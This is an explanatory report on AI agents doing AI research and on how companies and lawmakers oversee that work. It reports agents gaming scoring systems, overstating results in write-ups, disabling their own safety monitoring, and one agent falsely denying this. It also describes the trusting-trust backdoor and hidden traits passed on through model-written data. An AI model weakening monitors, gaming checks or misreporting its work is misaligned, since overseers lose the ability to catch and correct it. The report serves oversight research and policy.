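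*VeriFine* (2026), a training system for models that reason about physical tasks, compares the judge's rewards with the results of a separate evaluator based on human annotations. If performance stops improving, or rewards rise while performance does not, the system selects uncertain, inconsistent and high-impact cases for people to examine. This should use their time well, but an error that every judge confidently accepts would not look uncertain or inconsistent. A company would still need some random checks to find those errors, and reviewers who could recognise them. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about research questions where human judgement is itself unreliable.

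### Agents that studied weak supervision

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can improve methods for using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment with a weak teacher of half a billion parameters and a strong student of four billion. The main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better, so the student was learning to judge. The teacher's labels contained many mistakes, and a successful method would get the student to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes.

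Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 60% has a PGR of 0, one that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5, and one that scores 80% has a PGR of 1.

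Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing code and findings. They recovered 0.97 of the gap after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use. In the invented example, the best human-tuned method would score 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

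One of the agents' methods treats the teacher's labels as unreliable. It prompts the untrained student for labels using several wordings, estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, and combines the two sources into a probability for each label. The student trains on those probabilities, and the method then revises them using what the student has learned. Wen and colleagues say they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

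People helped the agents succeed by choosing a problem with a clear numerical score, building the datasets, and giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The comparison with people is also uneven, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

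The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. The test labels were hidden, but repeated scoring still let the agents adapt to that test, so performance on other tasks is better evidence that a method is general. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding.

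Wen and colleagues then tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial provides little evidence about the one that reached 0.97. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's opinions too crudely. Even so, the agents' success with two small models does not show that their methods would work on the models a company deploys.

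Some agents also raised their scores by exploiting the data or the scoring system instead of improving supervision. Wen and colleagues disqualified those entries. They had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat during training produced weaker safety tools when researchers asked it to help build them.

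### Letting agents fix alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents a more direct part in shaping other models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods against ten known failures, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

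The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average proposal from experienced human researchers. But each researcher submitted an idea they could not test and revise, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run. The best human proposal also came much closer to the agents' best method, which performed 20% better.

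In the test most relevant to supervising a successor, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that this training closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The test is better evidence about production models than the April trial, but it covers only ten failures that already had benchmarks. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

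A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before it ran. In most of the study the agents were copies of the same model, so the monitor could have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also used the operating system to keep the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 search 1,601 records of the agents' work, it found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. But the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor failed to recognise, and estimating how much it missed would require people to examine a sample of the records it cleared.

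## What AI companies report about their own use

In the experiments on automated supervision, researchers chose the problem and built the data before any agent started work. Agents inside an AI company work on whatever the staff need, which can include the training code, tests and monitors for the next model. The companies hold nearly all the records of this work and decide what to publish, so each figure's value as evidence depends heavily on who measured it and how.

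### Code and productivity at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that its software can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates also count scripts and experimental code.

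The 80% figure covers only who wrote each line, not who requested or approved the change. A line that moves a button counts as much as a line that changes an alert rule. A company where people read every line Claude writes could report the same 80% as one where they read a tenth, even though the two are in very different positions.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere in the same article it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so the two baselines differ mainly in whether they include 2025, the first year of the rise. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

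Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as lines were before 2025, and every economic model he tried then put the gain in a researcher's output from coding agents at more than twofold. A common model of this kind is

research output = (coding)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

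where a is the importance of coding, from 0 to 1. If a is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. But if Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in coding is fourfold and the gain falls to 2. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, so Claude helped to check an estimate of its own usefulness.

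Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

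Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for more information about the poll, including the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and that the February 2026 risk report, which relied on the survey, did not adequately support its own conclusion.

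Even an accurate estimate of speed can be a poor guide to value. METR (2026) separates the two in its survey of AI use, because people with fast tools take on tasks they would otherwise have left alone. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut a class of errors by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened without Claude, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

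A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems by comparing similar work with and without AI. METR (2026) began a new one in August 2025 but could not get a reliable estimate of the speed-up. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. As the tools become more useful, fewer people are willing to work without them for a study, so company surveys may remain one of the few sources of evidence, even though they are weak.

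### Claude as reviewer and judge

An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached production. Engineers and the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs.

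That result doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every change would have scored 100%. It also doesn't account for the growth in code. Suppose a company used to have 30 serious bugs a year, of which the reviewer would have stopped 10. If its engineers now merge eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, there will be 240 bugs, and the reviewer will stop 80 and let 160 through, more than five times the original 30.

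There is also some reason to doubt that the reviewer will keep catching a third of bugs. Anthropic describes the old bugs as mistakes its engineers made, so the test mostly had Claude reviewing code written by humans, whereas Claude now usually writes the code too. In the experiments on model judges, most judges were more likely to pass a failing answer if they had written it, and the same weakness could affect code review. A more relevant test would plant known bugs in code that Claude wrote, then count how many the reviewer finds and how often it objects to sound code.

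Claude also produces some of Anthropic's evidence about Claude. The company reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic also reports a steady fall in how often staff correct Claude or take over from it, which fits with the rising success rate. But users can also stop correcting an agent because they have stopped checking its work closely, which would raise the measured success rate without any improvement in the work.

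In another test, Anthropic did more to check its judge. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each for a next step. The judge, a separate Claude that could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

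The test favoured the models because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. Anthropic therefore repeated it on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was evidently not just favouring Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that newer models are better at noticing bad choices, but it doesn't show how well they would direct a whole session.

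### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI said in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had been instrumental in creating itself. The company's team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This was an indirect form of self-improvement, with people running the project.

OpenAI gave much more detail in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) called the disclosure "unusually granular", and it describes daily work more fully than a single productivity figure could.

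By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The tenth who used the most were each using more than $7,000 a day. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than the staff worked.

Running time measures effort, not results. Five agents that each spend eight hours on the same failed repair add five workdays to the total. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but part of the increase could be because OpenAI's supply of computing had grown considerably. The company says such measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

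The drop in requests for human technical support is less direct evidence but perhaps more convincing, because nobody designed it as a measure of AI. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Traffic also fell on one of the main internal channels for technical support from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers seem to be taking these problems to agents instead, which suggests they find the answers good enough.

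OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. According to an automated classifier, agents became more successful at tasks of various lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

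Monitoring a training run is more sensitive work than its small share of these statistics suggests. An agent watching a run overnight might restart it after a crash or dismiss a strange result as noise. Dismissing the result affects what people learn about the new model, but the usage figures count it like any other output.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has examined some of the evidence behind these company accounts. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and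 free use of their models. They also point out that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures from the assessment:

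| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 2 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the index may understate what they can do.

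METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI. That roughly matches splitting a doubling into two factors that multiply to 2, with 1.74 (2⁰·⁸) from AI and 1.15 from other causes.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced it. New training methods can have such an effect. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models trained to reason at length before answering had improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. A faster trend in scores therefore does not by itself show that AI did the research, and the estimate of 80% needs other evidence.

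Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. Models improve through more computing and through better methods. If the supply of computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
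2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today may be about ten times what people could supply alone.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated result. But the calculation depends heavily on its first step, where raising the figure from 2 to 3 more than doubles the result of the second step. The staff reports also have the same weaknesses as the earlier poll. A modest acceleration in the final models can hide a large increase in the work that somebody ought to review, which is the important point for oversight.

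People still direct most of that work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did report "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

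### What Anthropic redacted

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers.

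The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. Readers can therefore examine the argument that Anthropic has accelerated, but hardly the explanation for it, which is the part that concerns AI building AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the question.

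The arrangement had other limits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. During this period, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticised them anyway, which makes its account more credible.

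A disagreement over how Anthropic described its research speed-up shows the value of outside access most clearly. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

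The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but a factor of two matters under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it did not tell readers how close the call was.

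Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was surprised METR's findings had surprised so many people. He notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. He reads METR as implying that the evidence it could not publish is stronger than the evidence it could. That may well be true, though only METR and Anthropic can judge.

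### Why agents can speed up research and still fail at it

Two studies give a less favourable view of what agents can do alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

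Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

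In the companies' own tests, results are strongest where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real savings in training, because they depend on how slow the starting code is. The comparison between models is still fair because each one received the same task.

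In that test, a clock measures the agent's progress and the correctness checks reject most mistakes. A new training method has to work in ways that nobody has listed in advance, and the agent has to choose experiments that would show whether it does. An agent can be extremely good at the kind of work in the test and poor at developing training methods.

A laboratory can also speed up its research without having agents choose ideas or judge results. Suppose a researcher spends 5 days of a project on those two tasks and 20 days coding, running and repairing experiments. If agents reduce the 20 days to 4, the project takes 9 days instead of 25, so the researcher works almost three times as fast while still making every important decision. An agent that did the whole project alone might finish sooner but reach a conclusion that the researcher would reject.

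The company figures and the two studies are compatible because METR measured what people and agents achieved together on well-specified tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents concluded without human help. OpenAI's finding that most of its longer successful tasks needed an intervention fits this explanation. The studies cover only a few questions and particular models, so they are evidence of how agents worked in 2026, not of a lasting limit.

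Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This is a problem for reviewers who rely mainly on agents' summaries. A reviewer who accepted an exaggerated account of a training method would waste some computing, but if the account were of a new monitor, the reviewer might switch off the existing monitor.

### When agents weakened their own monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it tested its research environments for weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more of them.

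OpenAI's figures show how restrictions on one system can move work to another. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on a model called Astra to more secure environments after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The restrictions were meant to secure Astra, and a control that covers a single model may do little to slow the laboratory's research as a whole.

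On October 20 OpenAI disclosed a more direct example of agents changing a control procedure. Two agents doing ordinary coding work had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One denied it when asked, and some workloads that agents had launched ran without monitoring. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever prevents it from finishing a task, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

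Persistence could account for the edits more easily than for the denial. An agent that saw the change as a normal part of its task would have no obvious reason to hide it, although it might have lost track of what it had done or described its work inaccurately, as models often do. Clearer instructions might stop an agent from misreading its permissions, but they would not help much if it knew the change was forbidden. In either case, asking the agent what it did is not an adequate check, and the company needs a change log that the agent cannot edit.

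These cases resemble the coding agent that relaxed its alert rule because most alerts were noise. Both OpenAI agents had a job and enough access to change the monitoring, and no approval step stopped them in time. Nobody had to train them to resist oversight or give them a harmful request.

Case reports of this kind show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. To calculate a rate, OpenAI would need to know how many agent sessions had an opportunity to weaken monitoring and how many did so without anyone noticing. If a company finds 2 cases among 60,000 sessions, the observed rate is 1 in 30,000, but if its monitors catch only a tenth of such cases, the true rate is 1 in 3,000. The number of unnoticed cases is especially hard to estimate here, because a weakened monitor may fail to record the sessions that matter most.

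Deliberate tests can help find weaknesses before an agent does. Bot Mutiny also reports a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research looked for ways around the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. The exercise also shows what could go wrong but not how often it does, though it has the advantage that the testers wanted to find and report the faults.

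People can damage a control procedure without help from an agent. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training. Companies read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive, which is useful only while the model has little incentive to make its reasoning look good. If training rewards reasoning that a grader likes, a model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior.

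The grading error and the October incidents had different causes, but both threatened the evidence that people use to supervise models. A rule requiring human approval only for changes written by agents would have missed the grading error, because people made it. The rule would have caught the October edits only if the agents could not have installed them without approval. A human mistake in a training setup is also easier to investigate, because engineers can trace it through the code and ask the person who made it. After one of its agents gave a false answer, OpenAI had to reconstruct the event from other records, some of which may have depended on the monitoring that the agents had weakened.

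## Rules for reviewing changes to control procedures

Under an old rule of office work, whoever makes a change should not also approve it. That rule might have stopped both OpenAI's grading error, which people caused, and its October incidents, which agents caused. AI companies and legislatures have begun to write similar rules for AI development. A written rule is evidence of what an institution requires, but only records of actual reviews could show whether people follow it and whether the reviews catch problems. Institutions rarely publish those records.

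### Separation of duties

Accountants call the rule separation of duties. One clerk approves a payment, another sends the money, and someone else compares the books with the bank statement. A thief then needs accomplices, and several people have a chance to catch an honest mistake. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditing firms from keeping the books of the companies they audit, since they would be auditing their own work.

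On software teams, a programmer writes a change, a colleague approves it, and an automated system with its own credentials installs it. This works because the colleague has a different mind as well as a different login. Two agents running on the same model can have separate logins and still overlook the same fault. A company that wrote "a second reviewer must approve" in its handbook ten years ago had no reason to define "second", but now it has reason to say whether another agent running on the same model counts.

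### The compiler problem

Programmers met a purer form of the problem in the compiler, the program that turns source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. A compiler is a program too, so people usually build a new version of it with the old one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could hide a backdoor in that loop:

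1. The attacker alters the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. He adds another alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it puts both alterations into the result.
3. He compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He restores the original source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now shows nothing wrong. But the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every login program and new compiler it builds, so rebuilding everything from clean source doesn't remove it. Thompson concluded that even careful reading of source code can't establish that a program is safe if the tool that built it isn't.

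David A. Wheeler worked out a practical defence in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Call the suspect compiler A and its published source S, and suppose that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles S. The check needs an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, contains different machine code from A, because T has its own way of generating code, but it should behave as S describes.
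2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A hasn't been tampered with, X and A behave the same way, so they compile the same source into identical machine code, and Y matches A. If A carries Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, Y and A differ. T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation, so an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T in matching ways to avoid detection.

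Something close to Thompson's loop exists in language models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same original model on the numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Nobody could have detected the preference by reading the numbers, so a company can't vouch for the training data one of its models writes for a successor just by reading it. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which supports Wheeler's idea of bringing in a tool with a different history.

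Wheeler's remedy applies less well to AI reviewers than Thompson's attack does, because it depends on an exact match. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final comparison must match. Agreement between AI reviewers is not as reliable a test, since two sound reviewers may disagree about a change for good reasons and two unsound ones may agree. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other companies also became more lenient towards answers that training had fitted to a single judge. There is also no source code for good judgement from which someone could rebuild a reviewer and compare the results. A reviewer from another company still lowers the chance of a shared error, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

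Exact comparison works for the parts of a control procedure that are ordinary programs. Anyone can run the old and new tests on the same code and see where the results differ.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* listed safety policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon that treated AI-driven AI research as a risk. Google DeepMind's policy then referred to "risks of the misuse of models" that can speed up AI progress. Misuse implies a person with bad intentions, but an agent may loosen its own alert rule to finish a task without any such person being involved. In September 2025, the company extended its framework to cover models that act in unintended ways while taking part in AI development.

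| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Does a new scaffold prompt an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026)** | An early warning when the pace of progress roughly doubles | Not by itself |
| **OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025)** | High: like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Yes, if it makes an agentic system substantially more capable |
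| **Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025, updated April 2026)** | Progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, or a model that can do the work of any Google AI research team at a similar cost | Not by itself |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that all three companies schedule new assessments largely around training, usually when a round of training finishes or effective compute jumps. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods. The companies test their models with strong scaffolds, but if an agent rewrites its scaffold a week after the test, they normally don't examine the new version until the next training event.

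Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this partly by calling for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated, because the company had no better measure of their effect. That clause would eventually have led to an assessment of an improved scaffold, but an agent that can edit its own code every day could change a lot in six months.

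A more basic gap is that the thresholds measure what a model can do or how fast research is moving, so they miss changes that don't make anything more capable. An agent can loosen its own alert rule without crossing any of them, however good the assessment schedule is. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that OpenAI has rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for self-improvement for the first time. The framework's main requirement for that rating is stronger security, which protects the model from theft but wouldn't show an engineer that the model had edited an alert rule.

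Anthropic's newest rule also takes effect only when a new model arrives. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait gives staff time to examine the model before it helps develop the next one, which the other frameworks don't provide for. But staff may not finish in 14 days, and agents running on older models can keep changing their scaffolds during the wait.

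### What the constitution asks of Claude

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to act and why. Its norms apply to each task, so they cover a scaffold change as fully as a new model. When Claude does AI development, it should shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the background intentions of the people it works for, and not towards its own view of what training should achieve or towards preserving its own traits. It should also give heavy weight to keeping its work and the models it helps build understandable to people.

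When Claude evaluates or monitors other models, including its own copies and successors, it should follow its instructions and show no special leniency. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and check it if the action could have serious consequences. Otherwise, agents passing along the news that a maintainer is reviewing a change could end up reporting that the maintainer approved it.

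These norms address tendencies experimenters have measured, such as judges favouring their own answers and models building successors as continuations of themselves. But separation of duties is meant for cases where someone fails to follow the norms. Some of the Claude agents that Chen and colleagues studied still tried to cheat. The constitution may reduce the number of bad proposals, but a company still needs someone other than the proposer to catch the rest.

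### What developers could disclose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) approaches the subject through the research process instead of the individual model. Its *Technical primer* on AI that builds AI, from November 30, 2026, covers steps that developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public follow the trend. It defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. By that definition, a scaffold that lets agents run experiments on their own increases automation even if the model's weights haven't changed. AISI warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure capabilities and test safeguards in time, and that each generation of models shapes the next one more as AI does a larger share of the work.

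The primer doesn't require any reviews. AISI had explained in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements, though its work with developers could later inform formal standards.

Companies already disclose some of the evidence, and AISI drew on it in a letter to the prime minister that the government published. According to ai-monitor, each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier.

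These figures measure how much work agents do. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how many changes to tests, monitors and permissions the agents proposed, how many of those people reviewed, and how many they rejected. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, found that what the public knows about the subject comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A company can therefore publish how much work its agents do without disclosing how many of these changes people reviewed.

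### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosures mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight when the company uses it internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. When they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on its capabilities and risks, but rewriting a scaffold wouldn't normally trigger this requirement.

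Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's October cases, agents weakened monitoring and one gave a false denial. OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether the cases also met the condition on catastrophic risk.

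New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that these developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A short deadline helps only once somebody has noticed the incident, and if an agent has switched off the relevant alert, the 72 hours may not start for months.

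Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could pick fifty changes to tests from the past year and ask for records of who approved each one and on what evidence. A company's report on itself can't replace this check, but a yearly audit would find most bad edits long after they took effect.

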